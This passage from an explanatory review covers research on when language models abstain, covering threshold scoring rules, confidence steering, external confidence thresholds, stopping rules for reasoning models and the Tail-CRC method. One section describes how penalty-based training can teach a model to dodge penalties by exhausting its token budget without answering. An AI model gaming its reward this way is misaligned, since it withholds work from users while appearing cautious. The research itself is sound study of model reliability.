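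The proposed remedy is to state a threshold t in the prompt and give 1 point for a correct answer, t for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer. An answer with probability p of being right earns p points on average, while abstaining always earns t, so answering gives the higher expected score only when p is above t. This is Chow's rule with an error cost of 1 and a refusal cost of 1 − t. Giving 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for an abstention, and deducting t / (1 − t) points for a wrong answer, creates the same incentive. The deduction is 3 points at t = 0.75 and 9 at t = 0.9.

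A model that abstains on every question scores exactly t, which makes a useful baseline. Any other model's score differs from it by

coverage × (accuracy on the answered questions − t).

For example, if a model answers 40 of 100 questions at t = 0.75 and gets 28 right, it earns 28 points for those and 45 for its abstentions. Its total of 73 is below the 75 it would have earned by never answering, because only 70% of its answers were right.

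Kalai and colleagues tried the rule on four frontier models. Moon (2026) reports in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* that all four abstained more as the threshold t rose, but still scored below the baseline at 0.75 and 0.9. So at 0.9, fewer than 90% of the answers they gave were right.

### The wording of the prompt and the value of the threshold

A model may abstain more under such a rule simply because the prompt mentions abstaining. Moon separated this effect from that of the threshold by testing 12 checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different stages of training. They came from four small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters: OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3. Each checkpoint answered 500 short factual questions under several thresholds, with and without the extra line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'."

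| Prompt | No scoring rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

The table gives the average share of questions on which the checkpoints abstained. At t = 0.75, the extra line raised this share from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from t = 0.5 to t = 0.9 should have increased abstention, but abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it. Other wording changes also affected abstention more than the threshold did. At t = 0.75, abstention ranged from 9% with an added request for brevity to 35% with a paraphrase of the rule. A prompt that set no threshold and only allowed the model to admit ignorance produced 55% abstention.

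Moon also looked for decisions that no consistent use of the rule could explain. A model whose estimate for a question stays the same can't follow the rule if it declines the question at a threshold of 0.5 but answers it at 0.9. Without the extra line, the checkpoints made at least one such reversal on 13.5% of questions on average, and one checkpoint did so on 40.1%. Moon concedes that stating a different threshold might change a model's estimate, which would make some of these reversals legitimate.

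Abstention may have stayed at about 92% as the threshold rose because it started at 93% and had almost no room to increase. But four other open models abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions with the extra line, and raising the threshold added at most 3.4 points for them. The checkpoints might also have been following the rule if they gave nearly every answer less than a 50% chance of being right, though such estimates would have been much too pessimistic. When Moon used corrected estimates from the same checkpoints, 46% of their answers passed a threshold of 0.5, and 71% of those were right.

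Poor estimates also explain only part of the problem. In a further test, Moon showed each checkpoint one of its own answers, stated the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. A checkpoint should give an answer with a stated probability of 70% at t = 0.5 and withhold it at t = 0.9. The checkpoints averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means that the threshold makes no difference and 1 means a clean switch at the threshold. Some of them seem to have mixed the stated probability with their own estimate, so the test doesn't fully isolate their ability to compare a probability with the threshold. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did much better, at 0.46 and 0.31. But in the ordinary task of deciding whether to answer a question, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 changed their abstention rates by only 3.4 and 2.6 points.

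Without the extra line, all 12 checkpoints scored below the always-abstain baseline at t = 0.75. This alone proves little, because they were right on only 35% to 61% of questions when forced to answer, and a model with low accuracy can gain little by answering. A larger model, OLMo 2 32B, beat the baseline comfortably but barely responded to the threshold. So neither a good score nor a high rate of abstention proves that a model follows the rule.

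### A threshold applied outside the model

The alternative is to have the model answer every question and let ordinary software decide which answers to release. Moon's version works as follows:

1. Tell the model never to abstain, and record its answer.
2. Show it the question and the answer in a new conversation and ask whether the answer is correct, with "true" and "false" as the options. Record the probability that the model gives to "true".
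3. Use questions with known answers to convert this raw figure into an observed accuracy. If answers with a raw figure near 0.9 turn out to be right 60% of the time, the corrected figure is 0.6.
4. Release the answer only if the corrected figure is above t.

Coverage can't rise as the threshold becomes stricter, because the software compares the confidence with the threshold. The next table compares this arrangement with the "I abstain" line on the same 500 questions, again averaged over the 12 checkpoints. The gain is the score minus the baseline.

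| t | Method | Coverage | Accuracy when answering | Gain over always abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | "I abstain" line | 7% | 82% | +0.025 |
| 0.5 | External threshold | 46% | 71% | +0.092 |
| 0.75 | "I abstain" line | 9% | 84% | +0.008 |
| 0.75 | External threshold | 17% | 82% | +0.012 |
| 0.9 | "I abstain" line | 8% | 81% | −0.005 |
| 0.9 | External threshold | 4% | 89% | +0.001 |

At t = 0.5 the external threshold is clearly better because it answers more questions. Its answers are less accurate than the few that the prompted models gave, but an answer with a 71% chance of being right is well worth giving at that threshold. At t = 0.75 the difference between the methods is too small to be sure of. There is a lot of room for improvement there, since a method that released every correct answer and no wrong ones would have gained 0.119.

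These results favour the external threshold, because Moon corrected the estimates with questions from the same two collections used in the test. TriviaQA consists of trivia questions, and PopQA covers both well-known and obscure subjects. When Moon fitted the correction on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA at t = 0.75, the software released 29% of the answers. It scored below the baseline and 0.071 below the "I abstain" line, which needs no labelled questions. The same raw estimate evidently corresponded to lower accuracy on PopQA, so too many answers passed. A correction fitted on PopQA and applied to TriviaQA was too cautious, but this did less harm. It beat the "I abstain" line at t = 0.5 and roughly matched it at t = 0.75.

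This is the same kind of distribution shift that made thresholds unreliable when they were moved from one hospital to another, and the remedy is again to label some local cases. For the released version of OLMo 3, 100 labelled questions were too few to beat the baseline at t = 0.75, and 200 were just enough. The method also takes an extra query for each answer. The correction is necessary because a threshold on the raw figures scored 0.65 at t = 0.75, well below the baseline.

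Moon also tried to train the rule into OLMo 3, using examples with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The trained model answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at the more lenient 0.3, which it had not been trained on. Training at four thresholds removed most such reversals, but the learned caution was still fragile. Both trained versions answered about 93% of the questions at a threshold of 0.75 when the sentence "Keep your reply to a few words" was added. Training worked better on another model, Qwen2.5-7B, which beat the baseline at a threshold it had not been trained on. Moon also cites Mohamadi and colleagues (2025), who found that models trained separately for each penalty did better than an external threshold when the penalty was high. An external threshold is therefore the safer of the methods Moon tested, but not the best in every case.

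### Evidence that confidence drives abstention

Although the stated threshold has little effect, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) found in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* that a model's abstentions are related to its uncertainty. The researchers turned 1,000 difficult factual questions into multiple-choice questions with four options. They first made each model choose an answer and measured its confidence from the probability it gave to that option, corrected using a separate set of questions. Then they asked the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain.

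The confidence of OpenAI's GPT-4o, measured in the first round, predicted when it abstained in the second. Confidence had about ten times as large an effect as a question's difficulty, its topic or the ease of finding relevant sources. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%. The pattern was similar in Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. The researchers left out Llama 3.1 70B because it abstained on only 4% of questions.

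A model that abstains when its confidence is low may still answer many of the questions it gets wrong. Forced to answer, GPT-4o got 637 of the 1,000 questions right and 363 wrong. With the option to abstain, it gave 300 right answers and 134 wrong ones and abstained on 566 questions. The wrong-submission rate fell from 36.3% to 13.4% of all questions, but withholding 566 answers at random would have cut it to about 15.8%. Selective error, the share of submitted answers that were wrong, fell only from 36.3% to 30.9%. This may be partly due to the prompt, which included a warning that some questions might have no correct option, although all of them did.

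The causal test used Gemma 3 27B, whose internal workings are open to researchers. Kumaran and colleagues chose 25 questions on which the model strongly preferred its answer to abstaining and 25 on which the preference was slight. The model had answered all 50 correctly, so the two groups differed in confidence but not in accuracy. The researchers subtracted the model's average internal activity on one group from its average on the other to get a pattern associated with confidence. They then added this pattern to the model's activity, or subtracted it, while the model worked through 500 new questions.

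Without any intervention, the model abstained on 28.2% of questions. The strongest push towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest push towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. A statistical breakdown attributed 67% of the effect to probability shifting between the abstention option and the real answers, and 26% to a change in how the model turned a given level of confidence into a decision.

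This is good evidence that something inside the model controls abstention, but weaker evidence that it is purely confidence in the answer. The researchers chose the two groups by the gap between the best answer and the abstention option, so the pattern may partly reflect a general tendency to pick or avoid that option. The accuracy figures also call for caution, because withholding many more answers improved accuracy on the rest by less than six points. When pushed hardest towards high confidence, Gemma answered 93% of the questions and was right on 53.7% of those. When pushed hardest towards low confidence, it answered only a third and was right on 59.2% of those.

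Kumaran and colleagues also told the models to abstain below a stated confidence, which they varied from 0% to 100%. Unlike Moon's checkpoints, these models did abstain more as the threshold rose, but they didn't switch where they should have. For GPT-4o, the researchers' fitted model puts the threshold at which it was equally likely to answer or abstain at roughly

1.80 × confidence − 97.6,

with both in per cent. A model that followed the instruction would switch when the threshold equals its confidence. At 80% confidence GPT-4o was already as likely to abstain as to answer when the threshold was only 46%, and at 60% confidence the switch came at about 10%. Moon points out that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when told to do so only below 10%. With four options, the most probable one must have a probability of at least 25%, so a model applying that threshold to its own probabilities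 would never have abstained.

The other models departed from the instruction in different ways. DeepSeek gave its confidence and the threshold nearly equal weight, as it should, while Gemma gave too little weight to its confidence. With the prompt written for GPT-4o, Gemma rarely abstained at thresholds below 80%, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that made it always abstain at a threshold of 100%. This fits Moon's finding that wording can matter more than the stated threshold.

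Differences in method may explain some of the apparent conflict between the two studies. Kumaran and colleagues used larger models and multiple-choice questions, and their prompt told the model to rate its confidence before comparing it with the threshold. Moon's models were smaller, wrote their own answers and saw only the scoring rule. In three of the model families that Moon tested, the larger model also responded more to the threshold when the prompt supplied the probability. A model's confidence can affect whether it abstains even if the threshold in the prompt has a weak effect or moves the model's cutoff to the wrong place. Developers who need a 5% error rate therefore can't rely on writing "95%" in the instructions.

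Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked inside ten open models to find out why they answer questions that have no answer. Just before each reply began, they compared the model's score for the most likely first word of an answer with its score for the most likely first word of an abstention. The difference between the two scores distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions fairly well, but it still favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable ones. The parts of the network that push towards an answer act early, while those that push towards abstention act later and are often too weak to reverse the result.

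Nguyen and colleagues then trained a small separate classifier to decide whether to answer, based on the activity of those same parts. It decided correctly 12.2 percentage points more often than the models themselves and made 2.5 times fewer unnecessary abstentions. This supports using a separate classifier for the decision, at least for questions that nobody could answer from the information given, which are a different problem from questions that have an answer the model may not know.

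### Stated confidence during step-by-step reasoning

If a model makes an error partway through a long task, a developer may want the system to stop before it builds on the mistake. One approach is to have the model write down its confidence after every step. Theron (2026) tested this in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens*, using school and competition mathematics and four open models: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Phi-4 (14.7 billion parameters). After each step, the model gave one percentage for that step and another for the solution so far.

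Theron used a much larger model, Claude Opus 5.5, to find the first wrong step in each solution. The model was given the correct solution but not the stated percentages. When tested on 100 faulty solutions that people had already marked, it picked the exact step in 85. Theron also checked 30 solutions from the experiment blind and agreed with the model on 28.

Among 2,017 solutions with an error, the models' average confidence in the whole solution at the first wrong step ranged from 95.1% to 99.9%. Confidence dropped by 10 points or more at only 8.7% of Llama's errors and at no more than 1.6% of the other models' errors. The models' confidence in the whole solution was also nearly identical to their confidence in the latest step, so it didn't reflect the risk that builds up over a solution. Four steps that each have a 90% chance of being right, given that the earlier ones were, have only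 a 66% chance of all being right.

The inflated confidence scores mattered less than how poorly they ranked the steps. Stated confidence distinguished a wrong step from a sound one at the same position in a solution only 50.0% to 56.1% of the time, little better than chance. A system that handed its least confident steps to a person would therefore send sound and faulty ones almost at random.

Theron then tested whether the models would react to doubt supplied by someone else. He cut off faulty solutions after the first wrong step, replaced the stated confidence with either 95% or 10%, and let the model continue. He did the same with correct solutions. The table shows the share of solutions that ended in a correct answer when the prompt also told the model to re-examine its work if its confidence in the whole solution was below 50%.

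| Model | After a wrong step: 95% → 10% | After a sound step: 95% → 10% | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.0% → 38.0% | 89.8% → 84.0% | 27.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.6% → 32.5% | 76.2% → 53.4% | 58.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 6.9% → 9.4% | 69.3% → 58.3% | 81.4% |
| Phi-4 | 3.5% → 38.5% | 90.3% → 81.2% | 20.5% |

Injecting doubt led every model to correct some errors, though most faulty solutions stayed wrong. It also made the models abandon correct work. Llama lost 22.8 percentage points on correct steps, more than the 15.9 it gained on wrong ones.

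The last column shows how reliable an outside error detector would have to be for this to pay. If a share π of its warnings concern real errors, each real error brings an average gain G, and each false alarm an average loss L, the warnings help when

π × G > (1 − π) × L, or equivalently π > L / (G + L).

For Llama this is 22.8 / (15.9 + 22.8), or about 59%. For Qwen, warnings would help even if more than two-thirds of them were false. Phi-4 seems to tolerate an even higher share of false warnings, but it made few errors on these problems, so its figures are based on only 25 faulty solutions, and its loss on sound steps could be due to chance. A detector that checks every step also has many chances to raise a false alarm before the first real error. If the chance were 5% at each sound step, it would interrupt nearly a quarter of solutions within five steps.

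Moon used small open models of 3 to 32 billion parameters, and Theron used small open models of 7 to 14.7 billion. Theron did not test models trained to reason at length and backtrack on their own, which might notice more of their errors. Both studies' results are a reason to test a larger model before relying on its self-assessment, but they don't show how well it would do.

### A separate model that predicts errors

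Content moderation is a practical case, since a platform may have far more posts than people can check. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from researchers at the company Zefr, the Technion and Reichman University. A language model judges whether a post breaks a rule, a separate statistical model estimates the probability that the judgement is right, and software sends the post to a human reviewer if the estimate is below a threshold.

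The language model must reply with one of four numbers, which stand for "no", "yes", "not enough evidence" and "the rule is unclear". The second model receives the probability the language model gave each possible reply, its stated confidence, and whether its reply was one of the two inconclusive ones. From past judgements known to be right or wrong, it learns which combinations of these signals tend to accompany errors. It is a simple weighted sum, so developers can see how much each signal counts. Bachar and colleagues also had the language model reason step by step, but this inflated its confidence and made the estimates worse, so they left out the signals from that reasoning.

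The two inconclusive replies lead to different kinds of handover. A post with missing context, such as a blurred image or an incomplete transcript, goes to a senior reviewer. When the rules don't clearly cover a post, the moderation team revises its guidelines or retrains the model, because a reviewer's verdict on that post alone would not remove the cause of the doubt.

Bachar and colleagues tested the system with GPT, Gemini, Llama and Qwen models on two sets of posts, one of which included video and several languages. They report that it balanced accuracy and cost better than any single measure of uncertainty did. They based the cost of a review on reviewers' time and pay, and the cost of a missed error on the business the company would expect to lose. A review cost about 64% as much as a missed error.

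Under Chow's rule, that ratio would justify a review only when the chance of error exceeds 64%. The formula that Bachar and colleagues use to choose the threshold adds the cost of every error that gets through and subtracts the cost of every error that a reviewer catches, which in effect counts errors twice. With perfectly calibrated estimates, it would send a post to a reviewer at a 32% chance of error, though in practice their best threshold was near 50%. A platform that copied the formula would therefore pay for more reviews than its own stated costs justify.

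The formula also assumes that reviewers are always right, because it counts every wrong judgement sent to a person as an error avoided. Moderators make mistakes, especially on the ambiguous posts that such a system sends them. If they erred on 10% of those posts, the extended version of Chow's rule would raise the break-even chance of error from 64% to 74%, and some reviews that look worthwhile under the formula would not be.

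## Reasoning models working under a token limit

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. It may use a few hundred tokens on one problem and tens of thousands on the next, so operators often set a token limit. If long traces also tended to end in wrong answers, the same limit could help identify doubtful cases as well as control costs.

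### Long reasoning as a sign of error

Researchers test this with a statistic called AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUROC of a score is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen right answer as safer than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Random ranking would get 0.5 and perfect ranking would get 1. For example, a model's right answers might take 2,000, 3,000 and 6,000 tokens and its wrong ones 5,000 and 9,000. The right answer is shorter in five of the six possible pairs, so ranking shorter answers as safer gives an AUROC of 5/6, or about 0.83.

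*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested eight open models on 1,171 problems, with eight attempts at each. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, output length predicted errors with an AUROC between 0.838 and 0.929, which is high for a measure that needs no extra computation. The average was 0.878 for the four models run without a reasoning mode and 0.872 for the other four. Length is therefore a sign of error in both groups, probably because harder problems take longer and produce more errors with or without a reasoning mode.

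The signal weakened in all eight models on the other four sets of problems, by between 0.079 and 0.220. On multiple-choice questions it ranged from 0.521, which is almost useless, to 0.798. Althoubi attributes the difference to the format. Open mathematics problems vary greatly in how much working they need, while multiple-choice answers vary much less in length. A length rule that works on mathematics could therefore fail on science questions with four options.

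Agreement between repeated answers held up better. For Qwen3-8B with reasoning on, it had an AUROC of 0.918 on MATH-500 and 0.805 on the other sets, but measuring it took eight attempts. Reasoning also made wrong answers more alike. Two wrong answers from the same model to a MATH-500 problem matched 51% of the time with reasoning and 38% without it.

*U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) tested three newer reasoning models on mathematics, science and general knowledge. Length alone separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.686. The paper's own measure, which reads signs of doubt from the model's internal activity, did best in the comparison but reached only 0.711. Length therefore does about as well as far more elaborate methods, but none does very well. An AUROC of 0.686 means that when a wrong answer is paired with a right one, the wrong answer is shorter almost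 a third of the time. Any cutoff on length would interrupt many sound answers and let many wrong ones through.

Comparing several attempts at the same problem removes the effect of difficulty. In *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, Mallappa (2026) had a small reasoning model (1.5 billion parameters) make 16 attempts at each of 500 problems. Length still had an AUROC of 0.715 on competition problems and 0.636 on school word problems, so length carries some information beyond difficulty, though less than the MATH-500 figures suggest.

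*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) compared people and reasoning models on the same visual puzzles and found different patterns. People's successful attempts lasted longer than failed ones on the same puzzle, partly because some people gave up early. The models' failed traces were longer than their successful ones. Results on intuitive problems pointed the same way, but on a third task, relational reasoning, the direction for the models depended on the analysis, and each model made only five to eight errors. Each model also attempted each puzzle only once, so the study compared different models, not repeated attempts by the same model. The results are still a reason not to interpret a model's persistence as one might interpret a colleague's.

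### A confidence score that mostly measured length

Length can also affect measures that seem unrelated to it. DeepConf, a popular method for choosing between reasoning traces, calculates the model's confidence at every token, averages it over a sliding window of 2,048 tokens, and scores each trace by its lowest average. It can then discard low-scoring traces or stop them early.

Mallappa found that DeepConf's score had an AUROC of 0.585 on the competition problems, well below the 0.715 for length alone. On school problems the two were about equal. After adjustment for length, the score's AUROC fell to 0.486 and 0.520, no better than chance.

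The score falls as a trace gets longer because it uses the lowest confidence value. A month's lowest temperature is usually below a week's, even if the weather hasn't changed, because a month has more days that could be cold. Confidence in a reasoning trace also drifts slowly, so a longer trace has more chances to reach a low point. When Mallappa followed long traces on competition problems from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens, the score fell by 0.74. Randomly shuffling the confidence values within each trace removed the slow drift and reduced the fall to 0.15.

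This result may not hold for larger models. Braun and colleagues, who used larger models, sorted answers into ten groups by length and compared only answers within the same group. DeepConf's AUROC fell by just 0.018, while the AUROC of another method, which runs the model five extra times, fell by 0.094. Braun and colleagues also compared answers to different problems, whereas Mallappa compared attempts at the same problem. A developer who wants to use such a score should therefore check whether it does better than counting tokens on their own model.

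Whether a system should stop depends on whether more tokens would help, and even a reliable link between length and error wouldn't show that. In the test that doubled Qwen3-8B's token cap, nearly all of the additional answers were right. Mallappa also simulated several ways of saving tokens when a model makes 16 attempts and the most common answer is chosen. Cutting every attempt at a fixed length was by far the worst, because it removed long attempts that would have given the right answer. Making fewer attempts did at least as well as any stopping rule.

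Reasoning models are also unlikely to stop on their own. *Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary language models with reasoning models of the same size on two sets of factual questions. The ordinary model with 32 billion parameters left 2,492 questions unanswered, while two reasoning models built on the same base left only 76 and 63, without being much more accurate. The models also tended to state higher confidence after shorter reasoning. Their confidence was better calibrated on mathematics and science problems, so failing to abstain seems to be a particular weakness with facts they can't work out.

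### Conformal Thinking

A stopping rule can combine confidence with token use. In *Conformal Thinking* (Wang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026), software checks the reasoning trace at every paragraph break and estimates how confident the model would be if it had to answer at that point. It can calculate this from the probabilities of the tokens in that answer.

If confidence reaches an upper threshold, the model stops and answers. If confidence is at or below a lower threshold, the model stops and the system treats the problem as one it can't solve. The lower threshold rises as the model uses more tokens, so the model must become more confident to continue. This stops a model that keeps working without making progress, which a fixed threshold would miss unless the model's confidence fell.

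The required confidence follows an S-shaped curve:

required confidence = l + (u − l) / (1 + e^(−c(w − sB))).

Here w is the number of tokens used so far and B is the full budget. The curve rises from about l to about u, c sets how steeply it rises, and s sets the fraction of the budget at which it is halfway up. With invented settings of B = 10,000, l = 0, u = 0.9, c = 0.001 and s = 0.5, the model needs 4% confidence to continue after 2,000 tokens, 45% after 5,000 and 86% after 8,000. If its confidence stays at 40%, the system stops it after about 4,800 tokens.

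A *false positive* occurs when the model passes the upper threshold with a wrong answer, and a *false negative* occurs when the lower threshold stops a model that would have found the right answer. Wang and colleagues measure the loss from a false negative as the share of the remaining steps at which the model's answer would have been right. If the system stops with ten steps left, counting the current one, and the answer would have been right at six of them, the loss is 0.6. The loss is therefore small when the model would have held the right answer only briefly.

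The operator chooses how much of each error to tolerate, and the procedure finds the thresholds:

1. Let the model use its full budget on problems with known answers. Record its confidence and its current answer at every step.
2. For each possible upper threshold, calculate the rate of false positives and add a safety margin. Reject the threshold if the total exceeds the chosen limit.
3. From the remaining thresholds, choose the one that wastes the fewest steps after the model has first found the right answer.
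4. Keep that upper threshold and choose the curve for the lower one in the same way, using the false-negative loss and counting steps with a wrong answer as waste.

The safety margin is necessary because a threshold can look good on a small set of problems by luck. The cutoff in conformal risk control meets its target on average over many labelled sets. The guarantee here is stronger and needs more data, because a threshold chosen from a single randomly drawn set must have a chosen probability, such as 90%, of keeping the error rate within the limit. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard formula for such margins, gives 15 percentage points for 50 problems at 90% certainty and 5 points for 500. With 50 problems and a limit of 20%, the error rate measured on those problems would have to be 5% or less. Sharper formulas give smaller margins, but the margin still grows as the set shrinks.

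The main test used Qwen3-8B on 1,011 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Wang and colleagues divided the problems at random 40 times, each time using about 50 to set the thresholds and the rest to test them. The error rates on the test problems stayed below the chosen limits with the safety margin, but exceeded them in many of the divisions without it, especially for false negatives. The lower threshold has more settings to adjust, which makes it easier to fit a small set of problems by accident.

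The lower threshold saves more tokens when the model can't solve many of the problems. Wang and colleagues combined AIME with GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and varied the share that the model could solve within its full budget. When three-quarters were solvable, the upper threshold produced most of the savings and the lower one added little. When half or more were unsolvable, the upper threshold alone saved little because many traces never reached it and ran to the end of the budget. Adding the lower threshold then reduced token use while keeping accuracy about the same. As intended, reasoning stopped at the upper threshold on most of the solvable problems and at the lower one on most of the unsolvable ones.

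The method performed less well when the problems used to set the thresholds needed shorter reasoning than those in the test. The false-negative rate worsened most, because the lower threshold depends directly on the number of tokens used. The upper threshold was much less affected. When Wang and colleagues set the thresholds on either AIME or GPQA and tested them on the other, the safety margin kept the error rates within the limits.

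The guarantee also relies on two assumptions that are hard to check with little data. Error rates must move in only one direction as a threshold changes, and adding the lower threshold must not disrupt the error rate of the upper one. Wang and colleagues tested only mathematics and science problems, and they note that existing confidence measures aren't reliable for stopping a model early when tasks are less structured.

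### Forced answers at a token cap

Conformal Thinking can stop a model before it reaches its budget, but a model may also reach a hard cap before answering. Chen and Li studied this case with Qwen3-8B and the smaller Qwen3.5-4B. At a cap of about 4,000 tokens, Qwen3-8B gave few wrong answers, but only because it rarely finished. It gave no valid answer to 92% of the 500 competition problems in the earlier test.

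In budget forcing, software inserts the marker that ends the reasoning shortly before the model reaches the token cap, which leaves it enough tokens to write an answer based on its reasoning so far. With budget forcing, right answers rose from 7.6% to 28.6% of all problems, and wrong answers rose from 0.4% to 10.6%.

The next table gives the results for Qwen3-8B at this cap, as percentages of all problems. The competition problems come from the DAPO collection. Omni-MATH is a harder set of olympiad problems, and Chen and Li tested on 300 of them. The last two rows add the training and the uncertainty cutoff that make up their method, Tail-CRC.

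| Arrangement | DAPO: right | DAPO: wrong | Omni-MATH: right | Omni-MATH: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model runs until the cap | 7.6% | 0.4% | 10.0% | 1.7% |
| Forced answer | 28.6% | 10.6% | 22.7% | 18.7% |
| Forced answer after training | 41.4% | 18.9% | 29.3% | 30.3% |
| Training and cutoff (Tail-CRC) | 33.9% | 7.1% | 16.7% | 5.8% |

On DAPO, forcing an answer raised the share of right answers by 21.0 percentage points and the share of wrong answers by 10.2 points, so it is worthwhile if a wrong answer does less than about twice as much harm as a right answer does good. On Omni-MATH, it raised the share of right answers by 12.7 points and the share of wrong answers by 17.0 points, so it is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does less than three-quarters as much harm as a right answer does good. In most uses where mistakes matter, an operator would be better off with no answer.

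Doubling the token limit was safer than forcing an answer. On DAPO, the model gave more correct answers with a limit of about 8,000 tokens than when it was forced to answer at 4,000, and it made less than a tenth as many errors.

### Why penalties can stop a weak model from trying

Tail-CRC first trains the model to solve more problems within the cap. Chen and Li used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and becomes more likely to repeat those that score well. A right answer earned one point and anything else earned nothing. They trained the model on 400 problems, with the same forced ending it would face in use. Training increased the number of right answers, but also the number of wrong ones, because the model finished more often.

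Deducting points for wrong answers during training may teach a model to be careful, but it can also discourage the attempts the model needs to make in order to improve. As in the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues propose for tests, an attempt then raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above 50% with a penalty of 1 point, or above 20% with a penalty of 0.25. A weak model may fall below this threshold on most hard problems. Under a token cap, it can avoid the penalty without choosing to abstain, by reasoning until the tokens run out.

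The training method makes this worse because it compares each attempt's score with the average for several attempts at the same problem. Suppose that of eight attempts, four are wrong and four run out of tokens. Without a penalty for wrong answers, all eight score 0 and the model learns nothing from the group. With a penalty of 1 point, the average is −0.5 and the unfinished attempts score above it. Training then makes the model less likely to finish, even though none of the attempts was correct.

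Chen and Li describe the result with a simple mathematical model in which the chance of making an attempt and the chance of success affect each other. Fewer attempts mean fewer right answers to learn from, so success improves more slowly and attempts keep falling. In their example with a penalty of 1 point, a model that starts with a 20% success rate recovers only if it initially attempts more than 36% of problems. If it starts by attempting 50% of them, both rates eventually reach 100%, but if it starts by attempting 25%, its attempts fall to zero and its success rate levels off at about 31%.

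Their experiment shows a milder form of this pattern. On DAPO at the lower cap, adding a 1-point penalty in training reduced wrong answers from 18.9% to 10.2%. But it also reduced right answers from 41.4% to 29.4% and raised the share of attempts that ran out of tokens from 36.1% to 58.2%. The model also used more tokens on average.

Chen and Li then gave both models an uncertainty cutoff with the same target. The percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones was 26.8 points for the model trained without a penalty and 19.6 for the model trained with one. But at the higher cap on Omni-MATH, the model trained with a penalty kept 4.0 percentage points more right answers after the cutoff. Chen and Li also did only one training run with each kind of penalty. Penalties can worsen results for a model that still gets most hard problems wrong, but these findings don't show that they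 are always the worse choice.

### Tail-CRC's score and cutoff

Chen and Li leave the trained model unchanged and decide in a separate step which of its answers to release. Their uncertainty score is an average over the most surprising tenth of the tokens in the explanation and final answer that the model writes after its reasoning. The score can be computed without a second attempt or another model, using only the token probabilities that many providers already return with an answer.

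A score based on the final answer alone did much worse than Tail-CRC's score, with an AUROC of 0.628 compared with 0.756 on Omni-MATH at the lower cap. A model may be almost certain of each token in a wrong whole number but less certain how to write a correct expression with roots and brackets. For example, the final-answer score rejected the correct answer −(2 + √3) on one problem and accepted a wrong whole number on another, while Tail-CRC's score accepted the first and rejected the second.

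Adding up the surprise of all tokens, which penalizes long explanations, could do worse than chance. For the smaller model on DAPO, before training, this total had an AUROC of 0.111, so it ranked the wrong answer as safer in 89% of pairs. An ordinary average over the text also removes the effect of length, and it did as well as the average of the most surprising tenth of tokens, with each doing better in 18 of 36 comparisons. Most of the benefit therefore comes from including the explanation and correcting for its length, not from focusing on the most surprising tokens.

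For Omni-MATH, Chen and Li used another 300 problems with known answers to set a cutoff by the conformal procedure, aiming for at most 6.5% wrong submissions. Wrong answers fell from 30.3% to 5.8% of all problems, but right answers also fell from 29.3% to 16.7%, so the system withheld 43% of the right answers it had found. Withholding answers at random until wrong ones fell to 5.8% would have left only about 5.6% right, so the score is useful, though far from precise.

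The remaining answers are still not very reliable. The system submitted answers to 22.5% of problems, and about 26% of those answers were wrong (5.8% of all problems). This selective error was 51% before the cutoff. Chen and Li also tried to certify the selective error itself, using the stricter procedure that needs more accepted answers. On Omni-MATH, they obtained a certificate in only 3 of 72 tests, and each one allowed up to 30% of the submitted answers to be wrong.

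Doubling the cap to about 8,000 tokens helped less than expected. Before the score cutoff, it raised right answers on Omni-MATH from 29.3% to 38.8% and wrong ones from 30.3% to 41.8%. The score couldn't separate most of the additional right answers from the wrong ones, so the system had to withhold many answers to keep wrong submissions near the target. As a result, only 18.0% of problems ended with a right answer, compared with 16.7% at the lower cap.

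An operator who can allow the higher cap of 8,000 tokens may not need Tail-CRC. At that cap, it got 39.1% right and 5.9% wrong on DAPO, which is 3.7 points more right answers and 5.1 points more wrong ones than the original model running without interruption. Chen and Li acknowledge that the uninterrupted model remains competitive when avoiding errors is a priority. Their method is most useful when the token budget is tight. At the 4,000-token cap, the trained model generated answers 2.2 times as fast as the original did at 8,000 tokens, at 43% lower cost.

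The wrong-submission rate can also exceed its target in a single test, as it did on DAPO at the lower cap. Of 36 combinations of model, cap and target, 28 stayed within the target, which is consistent with a guarantee that covers only the average. Over 2,000 random divisions of the problems, the larger model's average rate was 6.41% on DAPO and 6.31% on Omni-MATH, both just below 6.5%.

Setting a new cutoff was cheap, because generating answers to 300 problems with the larger model cost an estimated 73 cents. But these problems already had reference answers, so software could grade the model's answers. In a field such as law or medicine, experts might have to grade each answer, which would cost far more. Chen and Li tested only two small models, and only on mathematics. Larger models might produce better answers, a better uncertainty score, or both.

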